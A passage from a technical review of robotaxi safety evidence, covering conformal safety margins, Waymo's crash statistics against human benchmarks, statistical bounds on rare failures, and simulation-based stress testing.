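A margin around each forecast does not directly show how much room the chosen path will leave. As the section on optimisation-based planners explained, a planner tends to pick paths whose risks it has underestimated. Chang and Ahmed (2026), in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, deal with this by calibrating after the choice. In each calibration case, they let the planner PDM-Closed select a path, then measure how far its predicted clearance exceeded the clearance it would actually have had:

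- error = predicted clearance of the chosen path − actual clearance
- certified clearance = predicted clearance − margin calculated from past errors

One test used 300 driving sessions from nuPlan and allowed a 10% failure probability. When the software judged each path by a single forecast, calibration added a margin of 1.43 metres, and in 69% of cases the software could certify that the car would not touch anyone. When it used the average clearance across the worst of many sampled forecasts, the margin fell to 0.03 metres and it could certify 87% of cases. The certified clearance held in 93% to 97% of new cases. The margin shrank because the second estimate was already cautious, which left less for calibration to correct.

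Three hundred sessions are too few to guarantee a failure probability much below one in 300. The guarantee also holds only if the whole planning pipeline stays the same after calibration. Waymo's August 2025 update, after which its cars began passing stopped school buses, would have invalidated any earlier calibration. A company that changes its software often would need to recalibrate each time.

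### When the car's own driving changes the data

A new margin makes the car drive differently, and people then react differently to it, so the old prediction errors may no longer resemble the new ones. Lindemann and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the car's actions do not affect how others move. They consider that assumption roughly true of a cautious car among pedestrians, but it is clearly false for a car merging into a tight gap.

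Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) show in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* that the guarantee can fail badly. In their simulation, a pedestrian moves away from an approaching car, but the predictor ignores the car's influence. The target was for 90% of the pedestrian's paths to stay within the margin. When the margin was calibrated once and never updated, the share fell to almost zero.

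Their repair starts with a margin wide enough to be safe and reduces it in stages. At each stage, the car drives 1,000 times with its current margin r, and the software calculates a new conformal margin q from the errors. It then adds an allowance for how people will respond to the next change. When q is smaller than r, the rule is:

- next margin = (q + κr)/(1 + κ)

Here κ is a limit on how much other people's movements change when the margin changes. If the current margin is 2 metres, the new errors give a margin of 1 metre, and κ is 0.5, then the next margin is 1.33 metres. In the pedestrian simulation, the margin settled about 44% above the one-time value and met the 90% target throughout.

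This guarantee requires a safe starting margin, repeated episodes of the same encounter and a known limit on how strongly people react. The last condition is hard to meet in traffic because a small change in the car's behavior can reverse another driver's decision. A driver who sees a robotaxi slow slightly may go first instead of waiting, which changes the driver's whole path.

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, also alternate between driving and recalibration, but their guarantee applies once the margin and people's behaviour have stopped changing. The process converges if each change in the margin causes a smaller change in the next round; otherwise it may not. In simulations with two or three road users, their method improved success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods.

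*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) describes software that simulates how people would react to the robot's latest plan, calculates a margin from the simulated errors, and plans again. This avoids collecting new data from real people at every stage, but the margin depends on how realistic the simulation is. If the simulated people always make room for the robot, the margin will be too small for someone who doesn't.

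### When the situation is missing from the data

Rare situations break exchangeability even if nobody reacts to the car, because the calibration set contains few or no cases like them. The usual fix is to assume a limit on how different the new conditions can be and widen the margin to match. Long and colleagues compare two ways to widen it, either by choosing a higher position in the ranking of past errors or by adding a fixed distance. Both require a wider margin to allow for a bigger change, and a planner with a very wide margin will often freeze.

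The forecast error in some rare events has no useful limit. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 involves something absent from the calibration data, and the forecast in those encounters could be wrong by any distance. No finite margin can then guarantee a failure probability below one in 1,000, however many ordinary cases the developer adds to the data.

In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) try to keep the margin smaller by measuring what has changed between environments. They assume that an observable quantity, such as traffic density, explains the difference. A generative model learns how forecast errors vary with that quantity. While the car drives, the software measures the current value, generates artificial errors for that value and calculates a margin from them, adding an allowance for mistakes in the generative model.

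The test used a simulated two-lane corridor with two other moving agents. The observed quantity was the agents' average sideways speed. The generative model was trained on five environments and tested on those five and five more. When the car planned only once, at the start, a margin from the original data often led to collisions. The enlarged margins met the 90% target in every environment, and replanning made all the methods safer.

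Most of the unseen environments lay between ones the model had trained on. A long-tail case may lie far outside that range, or differ in a way that nobody thought to measure. For example, a measure of traffic density would not detect a cable stretched across the road. Rahaman and colleagues also acknowledge that without prior knowledge, no method can determine the size of the shift. They estimate it from a few examples of the new environment or from similar ones.

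### Recognising an unfamiliar scene

If the margin cannot cover a strange situation, the software might at least detect that it is strange. Koopman describes two ways a scene can fall outside the training data. A frozen or flooded road may be very different from every training example. A damp road may fall between the dry and wet examples, and the software may treat it as dry or wet when it needs a different response from either.

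The second kind is harder to detect because every measurement looks moderate. Combinations can be even harder to detect. Koopman asks whether a car would recognise a student with a stop-sign decal on a backpack as a pedestrian, or whether detecting the sign would override detecting the person. Both objects are familiar, so a detector that looks for unknown objects would raise no alarm.

The network's own confidence is a poor guide to its error because, as Koopman notes, machine learning tends to be overconfident on edge cases. Long and colleagues cite work that uses conformal prediction to limit the share of dangerous cases a warning system misses. That limit applies only to dangers exchangeable with the calibration examples, so a system calibrated on cars cutting in has no guarantee for floods.

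False alarms also limit how useful a detector is in practice. Suppose one mile in 3,000 contains an unfamiliar scene, roughly the share that Waymo's reviewers kept for the WOD-E2E dataset. A detector that catches almost all of these scenes and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary miles would raise about 30 false alarms for every real one. If each alarm caused hard braking, the detector could create more danger than it prevented. A gentler response, such as slowing down or leaving more room, makes false alarms less harmful.

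### When remote assistance can help

A car that remains unsure can stop and ask a person. Koopman argues that robotaxis are not currently viable without remote assistants, outside tightly restricted conditions, and that companies understate the assistants' role by describing their answers as optional advice. He gives four conditions for the arrangement to be safe:

1. The car has to know when to ask.
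2. The assistant has to understand the situation, which may mean reviewing what happened before the request.
3. The assistant needs enough time and enough control over the car to resolve the problem.
4. The company has to keep the assistants' own mistakes rare through training, qualification and monitoring, because the car often cannot correct them.

The first condition depends on the methods in this section, and it is the most likely to fail in rare situations because a car that is confidently wrong doesn't request help. The second can fail even when the assistant has a clear live picture. In Koopman's example, a pedestrian is lying on the ground, and the assistant needs to know whether the car hit the person or the person tripped.

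Remote assistance is too slow for most emergencies. Koopman estimates that an assistant may need tens of seconds to understand a complex scene. At 14 metres per second, a robotaxi covers 140 metres in ten seconds. The car therefore has to reach a safe state by itself before the assistant can help, and some places, such as a junction during a power cut, are bad for waiting.

The school-bus case in Austin, where a car stopped correctly but then moved because of an assistant's wrong answer, shows why the fourth condition matters. Suppose the car wrongly concludes that it may pass in 2% of such cases, and an assistant does so in 5%. If the assistant's answer always overrides the car's, asking raises the error rate from 2% to 5%. If the car proceeds only when both agree, and their errors are independent, the rate falls to 0.1%, but the car waits unnecessarily more often. The errors may not be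 independent, since glare or a blocked camera can mislead both.

Koopman goes too far in saying that every robotaxi incident in the news is a failure of one of the four conditions. The girl in Santa Monica stepped out too late for any request to get an answer.

Waymo's staffing in 2026 puts a rough upper limit on how much remote help its cars can get. CBS News reported about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for the whole fleet, and Waymo's June recall covered 3,871 vehicles, or about 55 per person. If every vehicle were on the road, each could receive an average of at most 65 seconds of help per hour. The actual amount of help could be far lower, since staff may be idle or doing other work.

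These figures suggest that a detector with a fairly high false alarm rate would be manageable on a normal day. At 20 miles per hour, false alarms on 1% of miles would generate one request per car every five hours, or about 770 an hour across the fleet. If each took a minute, 13 people could handle them on average. A surge of simultaneous requests, as in the San Francisco power cut, could still create a backlog.

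## How much can miles driven on the road prove about rare failures?

Assumed limits, calibrated margins and novelty detectors can all fail when something happens that their designers did not allow for. Counting crashes on real roads avoids this problem because failures occur there at their natural frequency, whether or not anyone anticipated them. But the worst failures are so rare that a fleet may have to drive for years before the count gives a useful estimate of how often they happen.

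### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a death. Its true death rate could still be high, because it may have been lucky. If the rate is λ deaths per mile, and every mile carries the same independent risk:

- probability of no deaths in n miles = (1 − λ)ⁿ ≈ e^(−λn)
- this probability is 5% when λn = ln 20 ≈ 3
- 95% upper limit on the rate ≈ 3/n

If the true rate were above 3/n, at least one death would have occurred more than 95% of the time.

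*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this bound to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries and crashes are more common, so the same calculation gives only 3.9 million miles for injuries and 1.6 million for crashes.

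The same miles can prove much more about injuries than about deaths. According to *5 млн км без единой аварии* (2026), a Russian-language summary of Tesla's first robotaxi safety report, the cars drove 5 million kilometres (3.1 million miles) with no injuries, while human drivers would have caused about nine. If those nine injuries came from separate crashes, the upper limit on Tesla's injury rate is 3/9, or a third of the human rate. For deaths, the same record gives an upper limit of 97 per 100 million miles, about 90 times the human rate.

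### The cost of proving an improvement

Most people want robotaxis to be safer than human drivers, and a small improvement is much harder to prove. Kalra and Paddock use this formula:

- miles needed = λ₁ × [(1.645 + 0.842)/(λ₀ − λ₁)]²

Here λ₀ is the human death rate and λ₁ is the fleet's true rate. The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring the fleet safer to 5%. The 0.842 gives a fleet that really is safer an 80% chance of passing the test.

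The formula gives about 11 billion miles if the fleet's rate is 20% below the human rate, and 215 billion if it is 5% below. Leaving out the 0.842 reduces the 11 billion to 5 billion, a figure people often quote, but a fleet that drove that far would have only a 50% chance of passing.

A large improvement is easier to prove, but the formula then becomes unreliable. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises this kind of calculation for using a bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. For a fleet with a tenth of the human death rate, the formula gives 70 million miles, but the zero-failure bound requires 275 million miles even with no deaths. The exact calculation gives such a fleet about a 74% chance of driving that far without a death.

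### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It is adding about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). The table compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance. The counts are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo published.

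| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo crashes | Expected of humans | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | about 80 | about 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | about 3 | about 58 | 95% |

The last row has the largest reduction but the least data. A count of three is consistent with a long-run average from 0.6 to 8.8, so even if the human figure is exactly right, the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%.

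The reduction also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with 404 expected. They had 88 rear-end crashes, compared with 169 expected, a reduction of only 48%. A car can do little to stop another driver from hitting it from behind. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

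A study by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, is a useful check on Waymo's own analysis. They read the reports companies filed with the federal government from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. The team could not calculate rates for other companies because only Waymo published its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

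These results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than the average driver on the same city streets. They leave out most of the failures described earlier because those failures hurt nobody. Waymo's comparison also excludes freeways. Its cars had eleven closed-lane incidents there between 1 October and 9 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. None caused a collision, so including freeways would not have added these incidents to the table.

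### Building the human benchmark

Nobody records human driving as thoroughly as Waymo records its own, so the human column is an estimate. Waymo's researchers build it in four steps:

1. They take police-reported crashes and traffic volumes from the counties where Waymo operates, keeping only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways.
2. They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi's record corresponds to the second figure.
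3. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since dense districts have more crashes.
4. For injury crashes, they allow for the estimated 32% that drivers never report to the police.

The fourth step raises the human injury rate by nearly half. Without it, the benchmark would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The researchers don't make this correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those comparisons probably understate Waymo's reduction slightly.

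Location matters more. The human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's San Francisco rate is 90% below the San Francisco benchmark but only 66% below the Phoenix one. IIHS found a 35% reduction in San Francisco for all police-reportable crashes, which doesn't contradict Waymo's figure because it covers a different outcome and an earlier period. But a company could change its headline number a great deal by choosing a different comparison.

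Koopman has argued for years, including in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, that it is unfair to compare a new robotaxi full of safety equipment with a population that includes drunk drivers and 20-year-old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports the results of an insurance claims study that Swiss Re conducted with Waymo. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars, so newer equipment explains little of the gap. But Waymo has no comparable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Waymo also doesn't adjust its benchmark for time of day.

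The serious-injury row may also undercount crashes, because Waymo includes a crash only if a police report confirms the severity, and marks the case "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. The row counts three crashes, so adding two that were left out for missing reports would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

### What the miles show about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. The serious-injury row includes fatal crashes, so there were at most about three fatal crashes, unless police reports were missing. The next table gives the upper limit on the death rate for each possible number of deaths, and the mileage at which that limit would fall to Kalra and Paddock's 1.09 per 100 million miles.

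| Deaths | Upper limit after 271.3 million miles, per 100 million | Miles needed to reach 1.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 275 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 435 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 578 million |
| 3 | 2.86 | 711 million |

Even with no deaths, Waymo would have been just short of the required 275 million miles at the end of June 2026. At 50 million miles a quarter, it passed that total in July and would reach 711 million in about September 2028.

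But the 1.09 rate is a poor benchmark for this fleet. It covers every kind of road and vehicle, including rural highways and motorcycles, and it counts people killed instead of vehicles involved. The American rate also changes over time. It was 1.73 in 1994, and *Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives 1.26 for 2023, which would cut the zero-death requirement to 238 million miles. A proper test would use fatal crashes on the same city streets. Waymo has published such benchmarks and says it will use them once it has enough miles.

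The drop in serious injuries doesn't show that deaths fell by about as much, because Waymo's crashes may not have the same mix of severities as human ones. When software overlooks a person or an obstacle, the car may hit them without braking. Such failures could be a tiny share of all crashes but a large share of the fatal ones.

### Software updates and new cities

All these calculations assume that the rate stays constant as the miles accumulate. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) gives reasons to doubt that past miles predict future safety, such as that any software update or change in the surroundings might invalidate earlier experience. He adds that the human baseline is uncertain and that companies have an incentive to choose one that makes their cars look safer.

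Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions because splitting them would leave too few in each group. A single version provides little evidence on its own. If a version lasts one week, the fleet drives about 3.8 million miles with it. Over that distance, the expected number of injury crashes is 14 or 15 at the human rate and between two and three at Waymo's average rate. A week is still enough to notice an update that makes the cars as dangerous as human drivers.

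A smaller deterioration is harder to detect. If the company investigated every week with six or more injury crashes, chance would trigger an investigation about one week in twenty. If an update doubled the injury rate, more than half of all weeks would still have fewer than six. Human drivers would average less than one serious-injury crash over the same distance, so a week without one proves almost nothing. The 2025 update that made Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses would not have shown up in injury counts.

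New cities have the same problem. Waymo reports no serious-injury crashes in three of its five areas, which its website presents as a 100% reduction in each. The zero-failure bound gives very different limits:

| Area | Miles | Expected of humans | Upper limit on Waymo's rate, as a share of the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10.1 | 30% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 84% |
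| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 158% |

In Atlanta, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of the same clean record.

The long-run figures are more reassuring. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a study of Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, in which injury crashes were 80% below the human rate. The reduction is now 82%, after many updates and several new cities. Serious injuries also don't seem to have risen recently. In its update at 170 million miles, Waymo reported a 92% reduction in serious-injury crashes, which implies about three by the end of 2025. Six months and 100 million miles later, the total was still about three, although some police reports may have arrived too late to count.

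Waymo's process for testing and releasing software has kept the average risk low so far. That is a reason to expect the next version to be safe, if the company keeps the same process. But a low average risk can hide a new fault in a rare situation.

Koopman's other concern is risk hot spots, meaning harm concentrated on one group or in one kind of situation. He imagines a country in which robotaxis cut annual road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a marked crosswalk in a school zone. The public would be right to object despite the large drop in deaths. Waymo's figures show no general shift of risk onto people outside cars. Injury crashes fell by 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. But there were only seven pedestrian crashes in total, too few to show whether harm is concentrated on, say, children near schools.

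### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

Crash counts measure harm that has already happened. A developer also needs to know how often its cars will meet kinds of surprise that are missing from its records. Good–Turing estimation, which dates from 1953, gives an answer from the records themselves:

- probability that the next surprise is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ total number of surprises

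If a company has logged 1,000 surprises and 120 of them are each the only one of their kind, the next surprise has about a 12% chance of being a new kind. This is because a surprise removed from the log at random has a 12% chance of being unlike any of the other 999, and the next surprise is in nearly the same position as the one removed.

If those 1,000 surprises came from 10 million miles, the company should expect about 12 new kinds in the next million miles. The method doesn't estimate how dangerous they will be.

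The estimate also assumes that surprises are independent and come from a distribution that doesn't change. If a power cut stops 1,000 cars and the company logs each stop separately, a log of 1,000 entries grows to 2,000. The estimate then falls from 12% to 6%, although the company has learned about only one more kind of event.

The answer depends just as much on what counts as one kind of surprise. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) studied data from wearable motion sensors. When they divided 14 activities by sensor tilt and movement intensity, they got 78 categories, and more of the probability lay in categories with few examples. With still finer divisions, about 95% of the probability lay in categories with fewer than five examples. Waymo sorts its crashes into 11 broad types. A developer that sorted its surprises this broadly would soon have no category with only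 one example, and would estimate the chance of a new kind at zero. Two surprises should count as the same kind only if one fix would deal with both, which is hard to judge in advance.

### Why a heavy tail keeps the number high

Koopman's two imaginary cars from the first section each meet one surprise per million miles. The first car has 100 equally common kinds of surprise and the second has 100,000. Suppose engineers fix every kind perfectly the first time it appears. The share of the original risk that remains is then:

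| Miles driven | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 37% | 99.9% |
| 500 million | 0.7% | 99.5% |
| 10 billion | almost 0% | 90% |

Finding and fixing failures works very well for the first car and hardly at all for the second. Koopman named this problem the heavy-tail ceiling in his 2018 paper *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*. He argues that a developer whose cars face a heavy tail of rare situations may never reach acceptable safety by test driving and fixing each failure. The car also has to recognise when it faces a surprise and stay safe.

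Good–Turing estimation can help a developer tell which car it has. The method estimates the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of surprises. After 200 million miles and about 200 surprises, before any fixes, the first car's log would contain about 27 kinds seen once, so the estimate would be about 14%. The second car's estimate would be close to 100%.

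Real surprises are not equally common. If they follow the Zipf distribution that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume, in which a smaller β means a heavier tail, then:

- chance that the next surprise is new ∝ n^(−(β−1)/β), where n is the number logged so far

Halving the chance takes four times as many surprises if β is 2, and 32 times as many if β is 1.25. Starting from 12% after 1,000 surprises, a company would need 100,000 surprises to reach 1.2% if β is 2, and 100 million if β is 1.25. At one surprise per 10,000 miles, 100 million surprises would take a trillion miles of driving.

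In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) consider a company that collects 100 million miles of road data and uses them in a much larger simulation campaign. Each kind of event that happens on average once per 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from the data. If there are many such kinds, the cars will meet one of the missing ones far more often than once per 100 million miles.

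### Unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

The international standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, because the system's design or performance falls short, for example when software misreads a scene. It sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) summarises what the standard requires for known and unknown hazardous scenarios.

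For known hazardous scenarios, the developer has to evaluate the risk directly and reduce it to an acceptable level, which requires an estimate of how often each scenario occurs. For unknown ones, it has to show that the remaining risk meets its acceptance criteria "with sufficient confidence". The methods include varying scenario details, systematically or at random, to search for new problems. Before release, the developer also has to define how it will monitor the cars on the road, since new hazards may appear later.

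The standard rightly focuses on the combined probability of unknown scenarios and the harm they cause, which matter more than how many there are. But the evidence is hard to obtain. If the target is one harmful unknown event per 100 million miles, the zero-failure bound requires 300 million representative miles without one. A Good–Turing estimate needs less driving, but turning it into a risk requires the probability that a new kind of surprise causes harm, which nobody can measure for kinds that have not appeared. Koopman and Wagner warn that if the distribution of hazards has a heavy tail, finding enough of the unknown ones may cost more than any developer can afford, even when all the evidence about known hazards looks good.

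### Adding what engineers already believe

The zero-failure bound uses none of what a company knows before the first mile. Bayesian methods can include that knowledge, but they normally need a full prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and an optimistic prior can bias the result. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao and colleagues applied to self-driving cars in 2020, needs much less information. In a simple version, engineers state only a probability θ that the death rate is at or below some low target ε. The method then uses the least favourable prior that fits this statement.

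After n miles without a death, the least favourable prior puts all the good probability exactly at ε and all the rest just above the human rate p. This gives:

- confidence that the rate is no higher than p ≥ θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

Suppose p is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε is a tenth of that. To reach 95% confidence, the fleet needs:

| Prior belief that the target is met | Miles without a death |
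|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | none |

Strong prior evidence can therefore cut the required driving by almost three-quarters from 275 million miles. In the last row, though, the conclusion rests entirely on the prior belief. The method protects against a badly shaped prior, but it does not test whether the 90% was justified. That figure has to come from design reviews, earlier versions and simulation, all of which are least informative about situations nobody anticipated.

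A single death can also undo this result. The least favourable prior can put the good probability at a rate of zero, which the death rules out, and confidence then drops to zero. Engineers can prevent this by assuming that the rate cannot be below some minimum above zero. If that minimum is a hundredth of the human rate, one death raises the requirement in the 90% row from 76 million miles to about 500 million. Under the ordinary bound, the requirement rises from 275 million to 435 million. Relying on a strong belief therefore reduces the miles needed if there are no deaths, but increases them if there is one.

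### Extrapolating from near misses

Near-crashes are much more common than crashes. Li and colleagues note that a large American study of everyday driving recorded thousands of near-crashes but only hundreds of crashes. Researchers can use extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually large or small values, to estimate how often crashes happen from data on near-crashes, much as hydrologists use it to estimate floods larger than any on record.

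The analyst first picks a measure of danger, such as time to collision, and keeps the events that pass a threshold, such as 1.5 seconds. Let y be how far below the threshold an event went, so that a crash corresponds to y = 1.5. For a high enough threshold, the theory gives an approximate formula:

- probability that a near miss reaches at least y = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The number σ sets the typical size of y, and ξ sets the shape of the tail. As ξ approaches zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). Suppose σ is 0.2 seconds:

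| ξ | Chance that a near miss becomes a crash |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 270 |
| 0 | 1 in 1,800 |
| −0.1 | 1 in 1 million |
| −0.15 | zero |

These values of ξ are hard to tell apart. With 100 near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so the first three rows would all be plausible, even though their crash rates differ by a factor of almost 4,000. With 1,000 near misses, the crash rates consistent with the data still span a factor of about 50. Li and colleagues object that the method depends on strong assumptions about the shape of the tail that are hard to check. They add that there is no agreed threshold for danger, since many events with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds end safely.

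Extrapolating from near misses to crashes assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of the near misses in the data. That may be reasonable for a car that sometimes brakes a little late in heavy traffic, but the assumption can fail in long-tail cases. If the software doesn't detect a pedestrian at all, the car can go from apparently normal driving to a collision without a series of milder events first. Near misses from ordinary braking don't show how often this happens.

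Near misses are more useful for finding problems than for calculating a death rate. Li and colleagues consider near-miss measures reliable for ranking events by seriousness, but not for estimating absolute risk. Koopman and Wagner want companies to trace the cause of every incident, including near misses, and fix it without waiting for crashes to accumulate. They accept that a company will have to deploy its cars before it can prove they are safe enough, but they require it to have good reason to expect acceptable safety beforehand and to use what happens on the road to reduce the remaining uncertainty.

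## How are rare failures found and their probability estimated in simulation?

The worst failures appear too rarely in road tests for developers to measure how often they happen. In simulation, developers can make dangerous situations more common, both to find failures that engineers can then fix and to estimate how often those failures would happen in ordinary traffic.

Suppose a search program makes simulated drivers behave as awkwardly as possible, and the robotaxi crashes in 50 of 1,000 runs. The engineers can study those 50 crashes, but the 5% crash rate doesn't carry over to ordinary traffic, where the rate could be one run in a thousand or one in a billion. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for language models, where finding a prompt that triggers a failure does not show how often the failure occurs.

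### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the likeliest way a crash could happen. In 2018, Koren and colleagues applied it to a simulated self-driving car approaching a crosswalk. A search algorithm controls the disturbances in the scene, such as how a pedestrian speeds up or how noisy the sensors are. A model of ordinary behaviour gives every disturbance a probability, and the algorithm solves this problem:

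- maximise log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(x_T), where x₁ to x_T are the disturbances at each moment
- subject to the run ending in a crash

The algorithm learns by trial and error. It loses points for every unlikely disturbance, and many more if the run ends without a crash. The penalty for ending without a crash shrinks as the car and pedestrian get closer, which gives the algorithm a signal that it is nearing a crash.

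Suppose the disturbances follow a bell curve, so that one of z standard deviations lowers the log probability by z²/2. A pedestrian could end up in the car's path through one movement of 5 standard deviations or five movements of 2 standard deviations each:

- one extreme movement: −5²/2 = −12.5
- five mild movements: −5 × 2²/2 = −10

The five mild movements are about 12 times (e^2.5) as likely. The search therefore tends to find combinations of slightly odd events, which engineers would struggle to list by hand.

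The most likely crash can be a tiny part of the total risk. Suppose the search finds a crash with a probability of one in 10 million, but there are 10,000 other ways to crash, each with a probability of one in a billion. Together, those others are 100 times as likely as the crash it found. The result also depends on the search's model of ordinary behaviour. If that model makes it almost impossible for a child to run into the road, the search will tend to return other crashes.

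### Scenarios written as formal specifications

Engineers can also describe the kind of danger they want to test. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, turn written descriptions into simulated scenes:

1. An engineer describes a situation, such as a car ahead braking suddenly.
2. A large language model translates the description into signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time.
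3. A program checks the draft and sends any errors back to the language model, for up to three rounds of repair.
4. A solver takes an existing traffic scene and changes the other vehicle's movement as little as possible until it meets the specification.
5. The solver then fixes that movement and looks for a safe response by the car under test.

The braking specification requires that the car ahead brake harder than 3.5 m/s² for a second, in a situation where a car that did not react would hit it. The car under test must stay on its original path until 0.6 seconds after the braking becomes noticeable.

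The solver has to create the dangerous situation before it works out how the car under test responds. Otherwise, the easiest way to keep that car safe is to move the other vehicle out of its way. When Zeng and colleagues let the solver move both vehicles to meet the safety requirements, the share of attempts that produced a valid scenario fell from 71% to 1%.

A planner's crash is more informative if a better planner could have avoided it. The solver's safe response shows that the crash was avoidable, but the solver knows what the other vehicle will do next. The team therefore also tested a response that didn't use this knowledge, in which the car kept to its path until 0.6 seconds after the danger became noticeable, then braked in its lane. This avoided a collision in all 284 valid scenarios from the main experiment and never required braking harder than 2 m/s².

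The team then ran existing planners on 100 valid scenarios from nuScenes and 100 from CommonRoad, another collection of traffic scenes. A planner failed if it caused a collision or left the drivable area.

| Planner | Scenes from | Failures in original scenes | Failures in altered scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | nuScenes | 0% | 6% |
| Flow Planner (learned) | nuScenes | 2% | 17% |
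| Diffusion Planner (learned) | CommonRoad | 3% | 13% |
| Flow Planner (learned) | CommonRoad | 4% | 18% |
| Reactive planner | CommonRoad | 1% | 8% |

These scenarios are mild because the solver makes the smallest change that creates a danger. In the nuScenes braking scenes, the car typically needed to brake at 0.5 m/s². The team then made the specification stricter, which raised the typical braking needed to 2 m/s². Flow Planner's failure rate in these scenes rose from 13% to 42%, and Diffusion Planner's from 8% to 11%. In the CommonRoad braking scenes, Flow Planner's rate rose from 14% to 57%, and Diffusion Planner's from 9% to 28%.

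The planners received the true positions of other vehicles, so these failures come from planning. But the failure rates depend on how severe the engineers made the scenarios, so they can't be converted into a crash rate on the road.

The method also covers only situations that somebody describes. Of the 37 types of pre-crash situation on NHTSA's list, the team could express 16 with its data and produced at least one valid scenario for 11. Those 11 types account for 47% of crashes, but four of them have only one valid scenario each. Language models make it quicker to write specifications, but this method doesn't use them to discover dangers that engineers have missed.

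### Generated worlds

The scenarios above consist of vehicles moving on a map, so they cannot show whether a car would recognise a flooded road. A world model can help test this. It is a neural network that generates what the car's sensors would record and updates the scene as the car moves.

Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model in February 2026, building on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind. Waymo's model generates both camera images and lidar data. Engineers can change the weather or add objects with a written prompt, and can make the car drive differently than it did in a recording. Waymo's demonstrations included a tornado and an elephant in the road, which its fleet is unlikely to have recorded.

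Generated scenes can also be unrealistic. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) write in *TeraSim* that earlier generators of driving video often struggled with realistic behaviour and physics, and that errors became more common in longer simulations. When a developer is looking for failures, an unrealistic one mostly wastes an engineer's time. But to estimate a crash rate, the developer also needs to know how often each scene would occur on real roads, and generating a scene from a prompt, such as one with an elephant, doesn't provide that frequency.

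### Why plain simulation needs 100 million runs

The simplest way to estimate a crash rate is to simulate ordinary traffic many times and count the crashes. Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, give the standard formula for the error:

- relative error = √((1 − P)/(N × P))

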